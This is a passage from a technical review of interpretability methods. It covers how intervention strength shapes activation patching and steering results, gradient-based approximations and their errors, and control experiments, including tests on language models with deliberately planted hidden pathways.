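Each layer normalises the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size before using it. Adding a vector changes both the stream's length and its direction, but later layers respond mainly to the direction. If v is at right angles to the stream, a push of 0.4 times the stream's length turns it by 22°, a push equal to its length turns it by 45°, and a push ten times its length turns it by 84°. The angle can't exceed 90°, so once α is large, increasing it further changes little.

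Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid the change in length by rotating the activation:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

Here u is the unit vector along the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to a. The angle θ is the strength of the intervention, so a difference between the effects of two directions cannot come from a difference in length.

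### A constructed curve, and the choice of grid

Suppose a component's activation is a single number z, and the rest of the network turns it into a logit difference of 4σ(z − 3), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the corrupted run z = 0, and in the clean run z = 6. Interpolating from corrupted to clean gives these values:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
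| z | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6 | 9 |
| Change in logit difference | 0 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 3.08 | 3.48 | 3.62 | 3.80 |
| Recovery | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.05 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.1 produces 4% of the effect, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 produces 70%. A sweep at only α = 0, 0.5 and 1 would not show this curvature, because those three points lie exactly on a straight line.

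A grid for interpolation needs several points between 0 and 1. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) used 50 evenly spaced points. If the relevant scale is unknown, it works better to separate the points by a roughly constant ratio. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) used nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, each 2 or 2.5 times the one before. A coarse first pass can show where results at neighbouring points differ most, and a second pass can add points there. A jump narrower than the spacing can only be located to within one step.

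Some strengths are worth including for other reasons. Zero strength tests the code, because the output must match the unmodified run exactly. A few very small values give the initial slope of the effect, and α = 1 gives the ordinary patch. In steering, negative values show whether the effect reverses.

The researcher should test every strength on the same prompts with the same random draws, as when comparing replacement values. For noise, the researcher can draw one noise vector per prompt and rescale it. For swaps, the researcher can draw one random number per coordinate and swap the coordinates whose numbers fall below p, so that every coordinate swapped at p = 0.1 is also swapped at p = 0.5.

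### Plateaus and jumps

The constructed curve is flat, then steep, then flat again. Janiak and colleagues found the same shape in trained language models, mostly from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. They took the residual stream activations after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, interpolated between them, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

For the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word, Qwen2-0.5B's output hardly changed near either end of the path and jumped in between. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions also jumped for the dissimilar pairs, so the shape doesn't depend on using distance as the measure. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions, and propose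 that similar prompts share a region while dissimilar prompts lie in different ones.

Training produces these regions. Models with random weights gave nearly straight curves, and the jumps sharpened with more training and in larger models. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the MLP layers changed sign along a path that seemed to cross one boundary, so the jump doesn't come from a single unit switching on. Patching after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

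Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, using rotations instead of paths between two prompts. They measure a plateau's width by its plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the downstream response exceeds a threshold T. The response is the distance that the second-to-last layer's activation moves after a rotation at layer 2, with the median taken over 30 short web prompts. For a pair of directions with response curves R₁ and R₂, the threshold is half the lower of the two peaks:

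T = 0.5 × min( max R₁(θ), max R₂(θ) )

This ensures that both curves cross the threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70 on one output measure, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost immediately. A breaking angle is therefore uninformative without its threshold T, although halving or doubling T did not change their main result.

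That result concerns mixtures of two directions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the push along each direction, as a fraction of the push that breaks the plateau on its own. They fit the points where a mixture breaks it with

s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, only the overall size of the rescaled push matters, while a larger p means that a mixture of two directions has to go further than either direction alone. The median p was 2.30 for directions that separate matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.02 for random directions. For the matched-prompt directions, p stayed above 2 in six models. It fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated those directions towards random ones.

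The effect is modest. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% longer than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the effect as a sign that networks suppress small errors while staying responsive to meaningful directions. They also say plateaus may reflect a general robustness that training produces, or a mechanism that pulls unusual activations back towards familiar ones.

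The width of the plateau depends on the direction being swept. In their example from Gemma-2-9B, the wealth and gender directions both produced a larger response than random directions for most prompts at every angle. A researcher who calibrates strength on random directions may therefore set it too high for a meaningful one. Conversely, a test confined to the plateau can find almost no effect for a component that matters in a full patch.

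### What theory predicts for steering

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what the curves look like in a simplified model. They make four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary divides into separate concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one of them.
- A token's probability depends only on whether it belongs to the context's concept, and is higher if it does.
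- The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no layers or normalisation in between.
- Training has been perfect, so the model gives exactly the probabilities in its data.

The steering vector v is again a difference of averages, here between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the first group of contexts, minus its average after the second. Steering then adds αM(z) to the token's logit, apart from a constant that all tokens share, so the steered probability is

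p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) e^(αM(z′))

The sum runs over all tokens z′. As α rises, log p_α(z) changes at the rate M(z) minus the model's current average of M. This average rises with α because probability moves to tokens with high M. A token therefore gains probability while its M is above the average and loses probability once the average exceeds its M.

This is why the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall as α increases, which is the paper's first theorem. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout. Suppose "joyful" has M = 3 and starts at 1%, "happy" has M = 2 and starts at 9%, and "the" has M = 0 and starts at 90%. "Happy" rises to 50% at α = 2 but falls to 14% at α = 4, where "joyful" reaches 86%. An experimenter who tracked only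 "happy" would wrongly conclude that strong steering had stopped working.

A second theorem shows that the target concept's total probability only increases with α, along an S-shaped curve. A third shows that the model's average loss on its training data rises in proportion to α² near α = 0. There is no linear term because the perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so a small push in either direction raises it.

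The formula also shows that the shape depends on what the experimenter measures. The logit difference between two tokens changes linearly with α, with slope M(z₁) − M(z₂), while their probabilities follow bumps and S-shaped curves. A count of how often a concept appears in generated responses can follow yet another shape, staying near zero while the probabilities of the concept's words rise, until those words become likely enough to be sampled.

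Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, at very large strengths, a real transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt and the curves level off. The residual stream carries the steering term αv to the output, and this term grows with α. The later layers take a normalised stream as input, so what they add stays bounded. After the final normalisation, only the direction of v is left.

They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. Individual tokens showed the predicted peaks. The loss was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large strengths. The share of responses expressing the concept was mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation became the most probable next token.

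The simplified model cannot explain the plateaus at small strengths, since its logits change as soon as α is nonzero. In real models, the plateaus presumably arise in the layers between the intervention and the output, which the simplified model lacks.

To choose a strength, the paper recommends first finding the largest α before the output clearly degenerates, for example by becoming nearly independent of the prompt. It then recommends searching below that value for the α that brings out the concept most while keeping the increase in loss under a fixed limit. The best α varies with the prompt, so a single value may be a compromise.

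### Gradients as the small-strength limit

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = gradient × (a₁ − a₀)

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to the activation, and one backward pass computes it for every component. The estimate extends a straight line from α = 0 to α = 1, using the slope at α = 0.

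On the constructed curve, the slope at the corrupted end is 0.18 and the activation moves by 6, so the attribution patching estimate is 1.08. The full patch changes the output by 3.62. The estimate scaled to α = 0.01 is within 3% of the true change, but at α = 0.1 it is 0.11 and the true change is 0.14. Attribution patching is therefore accurate for a small push but misleading if read as the effect of a full patch. It can also overestimate the effect. For a patch from z = 3 to z = 6, which starts at the steepest point of the curve, the estimate is 3.00 and the true change is 1.81.

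Integrated gradients replaces the starting slope with the average slope along the path from a₀ to a₁. The average slope times the distance is exactly the full change, 3.62, and averaging five evenly spaced slopes gives 3.58. Averaging only the slopes at the two ends, one of the variants Méloux and colleagues tested, gives 1.08 again here because both ends are flat. Integrated gradients estimates only the end of the curve, so it doesn't replace a sweep.

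In EAP-IG, the gradient method that Li and Subramani used to find circuits, the usual version interpolates the input embeddings and lets each activation follow. Activations then need not move at a steady rate, which causes an error that Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct. Divide the path into K steps, and let gₖ be the slope and aₖ the activation at the start of step k, counting from zero. The two scores are

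integrated gradients = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

conductance = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

In these two formulas, the subscripts count steps, so a_K is the donor activation. Integrated gradients weights all slopes equally, whereas conductance weights each slope by how far the activation moved while that slope applied.

Suppose z in the constructed example stays at 0 for the first half of the input path and then rises steadily to 6. With many steps, integrated gradients gives 2.35, because half of its slopes come from the stretch where z doesn't move. Conductance gives the correct 3.62. If a second component has a straight-line effect of 3.00, integrated gradients ranks it above the first, although the first has the larger effect when patched.

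Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks components by their true patching effects when the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that integrated gradients does not always do so. The proof doesn't cover transformers, where later layers combine contributions non-linearly. Wu and colleagues also used different samples of prompts to select circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The circuits selected by conductance overlapped with each other at least as much as those selected by EAP-IG did, and their faithfulness was comparable.

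### Detecting a bad gradient estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error of attribution patching to curvature. If M(a) is the output as a function of the activation and δ is the change that the patch makes, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the second term measures how the slope changes along the direction of the patch. The remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size. Zhang and Wang divide the second term by the first to get a reliability score:

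R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M·δ|

A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is reliable, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. On the constructed curve, the second term is 2.94 and the score is 2.7, which is a clear sign that the estimate may be far off. Adding the term raises the estimate from 1.08 to 4.03, which is too high but much closer to 3.62.

The curvature comes mainly from the network after the patched component. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component's own activation function. In three models, this was 2 to 66 times smaller than the curvature of the whole network and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04), and correcting with it produced errors above 750%. In the constructed example, the component is also only a number, and all the curvature is in the readout.

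Computing the second term takes one more backward pass for each component. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K steps and apply the correction at each. Their bound on the error shrinks as 1/K², though the error does not always fall as K increases. On the constructed curve, two steps give 4.28, which is worse than the result with one step, and five give 3.70.

They compared the methods on the five components with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

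| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

Five corrected steps take as much compute as ten steps of integrated gradients. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for a one-step expansion. On factual recall, both multi-step methods had errors of about 40%. Integrated gradients approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so the curves on that task may bend too sharply for ten steps to approximate well.

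Errors like these can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. For example, head 4.11, one of the early heads in the published Mary and John circuit, ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and one correction moved it up to 12th.

The score works better for choosing which estimates to recheck than for deciding which are wrong. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Rechecking the flagged components with full patches would also show whether the correction had overshot.

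### Results that changed with strength

Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude of noise on the token embeddings of GPT-2 small and searched for a circuit at each amplitude. They measured edge overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The relative variation of this overlap, its standard deviation divided by its mean, peaked at an amplitude near 0.2. They conclude that which components a search identifies as important depends on the noise amplitude, and they recommend sweeping it.

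This statistic shows that the reproducibility of the search depends on the noise amplitude. It is less direct evidence that weak and strong noise pick out different mechanisms. Testing that would require comparing the circuits found at, say, 0.01 and 5. If some noise draws push activations over a boundary and others don't, one would expect a peak at an intermediate amplitude, but Méloux and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also searched with gradient estimates, whose accuracy changes with the noise amplitude.

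In Asiaee's digit classifier, agreement between the full and reduced networks fell from 99.0% at 10% swaps to 68.9% at 50% swaps, so the effect size changed even though there was no search for circuits. These swaps move the activation about 32% and 71% as far as a full swap does. At 50% (p = 0.5), the activation is also an even mixture of two images, so the test is more severe because of the kind of change as well as its size.

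Comparisons between methods also changed as swaps increased. With 128 units kept, a method that merges units scored 0.956 at 10% swaps, against 0.917 for keeping the units whose activity varies most. At 50%, the scores were 0.483 and 0.493, a gap much smaller than the 0.046 margin of error on each. The choice of output measure made no detectable difference at 20% swaps or fewer, but at 50%, fidelity was 0.674 when measured by counting matching answers and 0.578 when measured by comparing the full output probabilities. A ranking of methods or a choice of measure that holds up under mild swaps may therefore need rechecking under strong ones.

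### When one slope is enough, and when the curve is flat

In some experiments, a single number summarises the curve. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models along directions for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. They measured strength relative to the size of the activation, and scored the models' answers to a moral questionnaire by the average rating implied by their logits. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score rose nearly linearly with strength, and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.90). The models' general capabilities held up at strengths of up to 0.20 in either direction.

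The slope makes it simple to compare models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.41 in the base model to 1.42 in the instruction-tuned version, so an intervention of the same relative strength moved the tuned model's answers more than three times as far. However, Yu and colleagues chose the layer for each combination by how well the score responded to strength, so other layers may behave less regularly.

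An R² of 0.90 is also a lenient threshold for linearity. Five evenly spaced points from α = 0 to 1 on the constructed curve give an R² of 0.98, although the starting slope is less than a third of the average slope. Plotting the residuals from the linear fit, or comparing the slopes in the first and middle parts of the range, would reveal the bend. If the slopes agree, one number is enough within the tested range, but it may not hold at strengths outside that range.

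Xun reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could read the variable of interest from the residual stream in all six sizes of Pythia at all eight stages of training. In 43 of these 48 cases, pushing the stream along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer compared with random pushes of the same length. The effect stayed flat across every strength tested, so this result doesn't depend on one weak setting. In the other five cases, the push moved the answer the right way once and the wrong way four times, all four early in training.

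The flat curves show that additive pushes at one place, along the probe's direction and within the tested range, had effects too small to detect. This is a narrower claim than "the model doesn't use this variable". The largest effect of a unit push in the study was 0.016, while the smallest effect the test could distinguish from noise rose from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. In the two largest models, the test would have missed an effect of 0.016. The strengths were also the same for every model and stage, even though the activations' natural size along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold. A push scaled to the natural difference between answers, or one along another direction, might still have worked.

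## Checking that a strong intervention works through the claimed mechanism

A strength sweep shows how much the output changes, but not which computation changed it. An intervention can produce the predicted answer by damaging the network in general or by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A strong intervention makes both more likely because it can create off-distribution activations, which are unlike any the network produces on ordinary inputs.

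### An effect that comes from disruption

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia-160M on the Mary and John task. Early in training, the model preferred the repeated name, with an average logit difference of −0.753. They replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with activations from a matching sentence in which "Alice" gave the drink. The average rose to +0.200, so the model preferred the correct name.

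A random vector of the same length as the original activation also raised the average, to +0.167. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from destroying what was at that position, rather than from the donor supplying the information that no name was repeated. In the fully trained model the two replacements again had almost equal effects, lowering the average from 3.790 to −0.333 and −0.336. The experiment supports the claim that the activation at the second "John" hurts performance early in training and helps later, but not a claim about what the donor's activation contributes.

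### A pathway that is idle on ordinary inputs

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation along a single direction. If b is the run's own activation, a is the donor's and v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

It replaces the component along v with the donor's and leaves the rest of b alone.

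Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it, so it is causally disconnected. The second would change the output if it moved, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt, so it is dormant. Let the activation be (1, 0) on the donor prompt and (−1, 0) on the prompt being patched. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because the first is disconnected and the second has the same value on both prompts. Patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives (0, 1). The output changes because the difference in the disconnected coordinate has pushed the dormant one to a value that no ordinary prompt produces.

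Makelov and colleagues built a small network in which this patch looks perfect. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Patching the third value from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two values gives (3, 2, 1) and the same output, although only the third value carries the signal in normal use.

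MLP layers in transformers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units and an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues searched for the signal that carries the position of the repeated name to the Name Mover heads. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the desired output. They ran it on the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and on the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along the remainder.

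| What they patched | Share of logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, DAS direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

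Most of the effect remained in the residual stream, but most of it disappeared in the MLP. Patching the whole MLP layer, which includes the DAS direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole component that contains it is a quick first check, since it needs only one extra patch.

### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and argue that the test also rejects correct directions. For example, the third hidden value in the small network plainly carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder produces 20% of the effect, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

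This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a direction, as defined above, uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this example it weakens it. The diagonal direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because the network has one output and only one direction affects it. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test can separate good directions from bad ones.

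Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is the better measure because several components contribute to the signal, and three effects of this size would together change the answer. In a second task, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only learn to return the donor's answer and would probably fail on other facts.

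When Wu and colleagues repeated the Mary and John experiment, they got nearly the same results. Intervening in the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, and intervening in the MLP flipped 4%. They also agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but they attribute this to the geometry of activations, since nothing prevents natural variation along dimensions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary in their small network, because rotating the hidden values would swap the roles of the two directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

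Researchers still disagree about whether such a direction counts as part of the model's mechanism. The answer matters for the claim that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs, but not for the claim that patching the direction can control the output. In GPT-2, nobody knew the true answer.

### Pathways planted on purpose

Off-distribution activations are common, so their presence doesn't prove that an intervention is faulty. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports them with three popular methods: patching along an average difference, DAS, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few learned features. The paper distinguishes harmless divergence, which doesn't affect later layers, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways.

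To test whether anyone can tell the two apart, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit computes

activation = max(0, u·x − b)

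where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. It becomes active only when an intervention pushes x past the natural maximum. Each configuration had 24 such units, and there were four kinds of pathway:

- Silent pathways are new units that write directly to the output.
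- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread the drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, some of which had no planted pathways. The interventions included full patches, average-difference patches and DAS, at various strengths. An intervention succeeded if the model gave the donor prompt's answer. To label the successes, they repeated each run with the planted pathways switched off. If the answer flipped, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

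They then tried to recover these labels without access to the switch. One group of detectors measured how far the changed activation was from natural ones. Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), repeats the intervention while holding every later MLP neuron, at the last token, within the range seen in natural runs that gave the same answer. The score is the resulting drop in the logit difference, divided by the typical natural logit difference. For example, if an intervention gives a logit difference of 3.0, holding the neurons in range lowers it to 0.5, and natural prompts typically give 2.5, the score is (3.0 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 1.0.

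The table shows the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Each range covers the four models and two tasks. The last column shows results for a version of HPC that first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | HPC | HPC with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
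| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, because these tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often need a larger one. More elaborate distance measures did better only in some cases.

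HPC's high scores on the first three kinds result partly from how the labels were defined. Holding a silent unit in its natural range means holding it at zero, which is almost the same as the switch that defined the label. The in-range pathways are the harder test, and no detector was reliable on them. The scores are also averages over configurations, and when Liu and Chen pooled all the configurations for GPT-2's pronoun task with silent pathways, HPC's score fell from 0.83 to 0.70.

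Optimised interventions often worked through the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with one of the first three kinds of pathway, the pathways supplied most of the winning margin in 81–100% of successful interventions. Strength alone could also make interventions rely on the pathways. They trained DAS on the unmodified models, then applied its directions at 0.2 to 4 times the normal swap in models with these pathways. In the Pythia models, 39–63% of the successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the pathways. In GPT-2, penalising DAS for unnatural downstream activity cut the share of successes that depended mainly on the pathways from almost 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, 92–100% of its remaining successes used the planted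 pathways even with the penalty.

### Unmodified models, and the limits of the test

In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had an HPC score above 1, including on the Mary and John task in three of the four models. The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen barred it from using the main direction of natural variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of its 154 successes scored above 1. Liu and Chen call these successes "candidates" because nobody can switch off an unknown pathway to check.

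The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about the kinds of pathway that the detector usually catches. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used the first three kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a change, can distort its scores. Tests on planted pathways show what a detector can find, but they don't measure how often such pathways arise in training.

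Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and random seed on a different graphics processor. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853. HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and one distance-based method's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51. They attribute these changes to differences in the DAS training and in a matrix decomposition, and draw conclusions only from averages over many configurations. A small gap between two detectors in a single configuration is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

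### Random and orthogonal directions

The controls below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. A researcher should run them at every strength in the sweep, because an intervention that passes at a low strength can fail at a high one.

The first control is a random direction of equal length. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, then added α times its direction to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On 617 questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rate fell from 0.61 at α = −5 to 0.52 at α = +5, a change of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions changed it by −0.8 points. Each error rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the random directions had no detectable effect.

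The second control is a direction orthogonal to the learned one, which lowered the error rate by 0.3 points. Across six models, the learned direction's effect exceeded the orthogonal one's by 4.1 to 9.6 points. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to the learned one, so these two controls are nearly the same test. An orthogonal control is more informative when the comparison direction comes from real activations and might otherwise overlap with the learned one.

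A random direction is also a weak control, because a learned direction may have a larger effect merely by pointing towards real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) pushed activations in GPT-2 small either towards another real activation or towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The final layer changed fastest after a push of about 21 units towards a real activation, and about 26 towards a random point. A stricter control uses the difference between two real activations unrelated to the claim, scaled to the same length as the learned direction. Another uses random directions along which natural activations vary as much as they do along the learned one.

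### Donors from matched prompts

The third control separates the donor's information from the disruption that any replacement causes. It compares three replacements:

- a donor that differs from the original prompt only in the feature named in the claim
- a donor that has the same value of that feature but differs in other ways
- noise of the same length as the original activation

If the information matters, only the first intervention should produce the predicted change. In the experiment at the second "John", the first and third interventions gave the same result, so the claim failed.

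Dahiya and Blondin then found better evidence for a narrower claim, that certain heads copy the repeated name. They chose the heads using separate prompts and changed only the name that these heads picked up at its first mention. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name in all four models tested, which disruption alone would not be expected to cause.

The logit difference can improve just because the repeated name's logit falls, so they also used a stricter measure: the correct name's logit minus the higher of the repeated name's logit and the logit of a name absent from the prompt. Replacing the heads' outputs with an average improved the ordinary logit difference in all four models, but on the stricter measure, the 95% interval was above zero in only two.

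### Distance from natural activations

The fourth control compares the distance between the changed activations and natural ones with the distance between two samples of natural activations. Grant and colleagues measured this with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. Given the planted-pathway results, a large distance is a reason to investigate, but a small one doesn't show that the intervention works through the claimed mechanism.

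Matching simple statistics doesn't make an activation natural. Giglemiani and colleagues found that real activations sit on flatter plateaus than random points with the same mean and covariance, so the network responds to the two differently. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, or holding later neurons in their natural range, gives more direct evidence about the mechanism.

### Output quality at every strength

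The last control checks that the model can still do things the intervention shouldn't affect, such as writing fluently, following a format or answering unrelated questions. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards gratitude or a lack of control while it answered questionnaires as 100 different people. The table shows the share of cases with a usable set of answers after retries.

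| Strength | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 100% | 100% | 97% | 72% |
| Lack of control | 97% | 93% | 91% | 77% |

This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on whether the answers support the hypothesis. It also shows which effects the missing answers could overturn. At the highest strength, the 72 usable answers gave an average gratitude of 6.19 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.85 when the model first wrote about a grateful experience. The average would have been 4.7 if the 28 missing answers had all been 1, and 6.4 if they had all been 7, so they could in principle remove the difference. At strength 3.2, the average was 5.72 and the same calculation gives a range of 5.6 to 5.8, so the missing answers could not remove the difference.

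Fan also ran the questionnaire without the writing task or steering. Average fatigue was 2.65, about the same as after writing about a lack of control (2.64) and higher than after writing about being in control (2.21). Without this baseline, part of the effect of dropping the writing task would have looked like an effect of steering.

Sometimes the output degrades so early in a strength sweep that the sweep can't show whether the intervention works through the claimed mechanism. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers. In early layers of most models, a probe could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly. Zolfaghari then steered the versions trained on correct answers along the direction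 between the two sets of activations, at one and two times the activations' average length. The experiment had seven runs, including three random seeds for one model, with 60 answers at each strength.

The rate of incorrect answers differed by 0.017 to 0.250 between the two ends of the sweep, against a standard error of about 0.065 for each rate. The rate did not change steadily with strength in any run. In six of the seven runs, it was higher at both ends than with no steering, as general damage would produce. Many of the inspected outputs at a push of one length or more were repeated words or fragments, and the automatic scoring isn't meaningful on such text. Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion and proposed testing smaller pushes.

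### What a flat curve can show

A flat curve is different from an inconclusive one, but like Xun's flat curves in Pythia, it only rules out detectable effects of the pushes tested. To support even that conclusion, the range should include pushes at least as large as the natural difference between prompts, and a positive control, an intervention known to work, should produce an effect in the same setup. The report should also give the smallest effect the test could detect. With 60 answers per strength and an error rate near one half, the error rates at two strengths have to differ by about 0.18 to stand out from chance.

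A flat curve that passes these checks still can't show that the model doesn't use the information, because self-repair may hide the effect.

### Why removing one direction is a weak test of necessity

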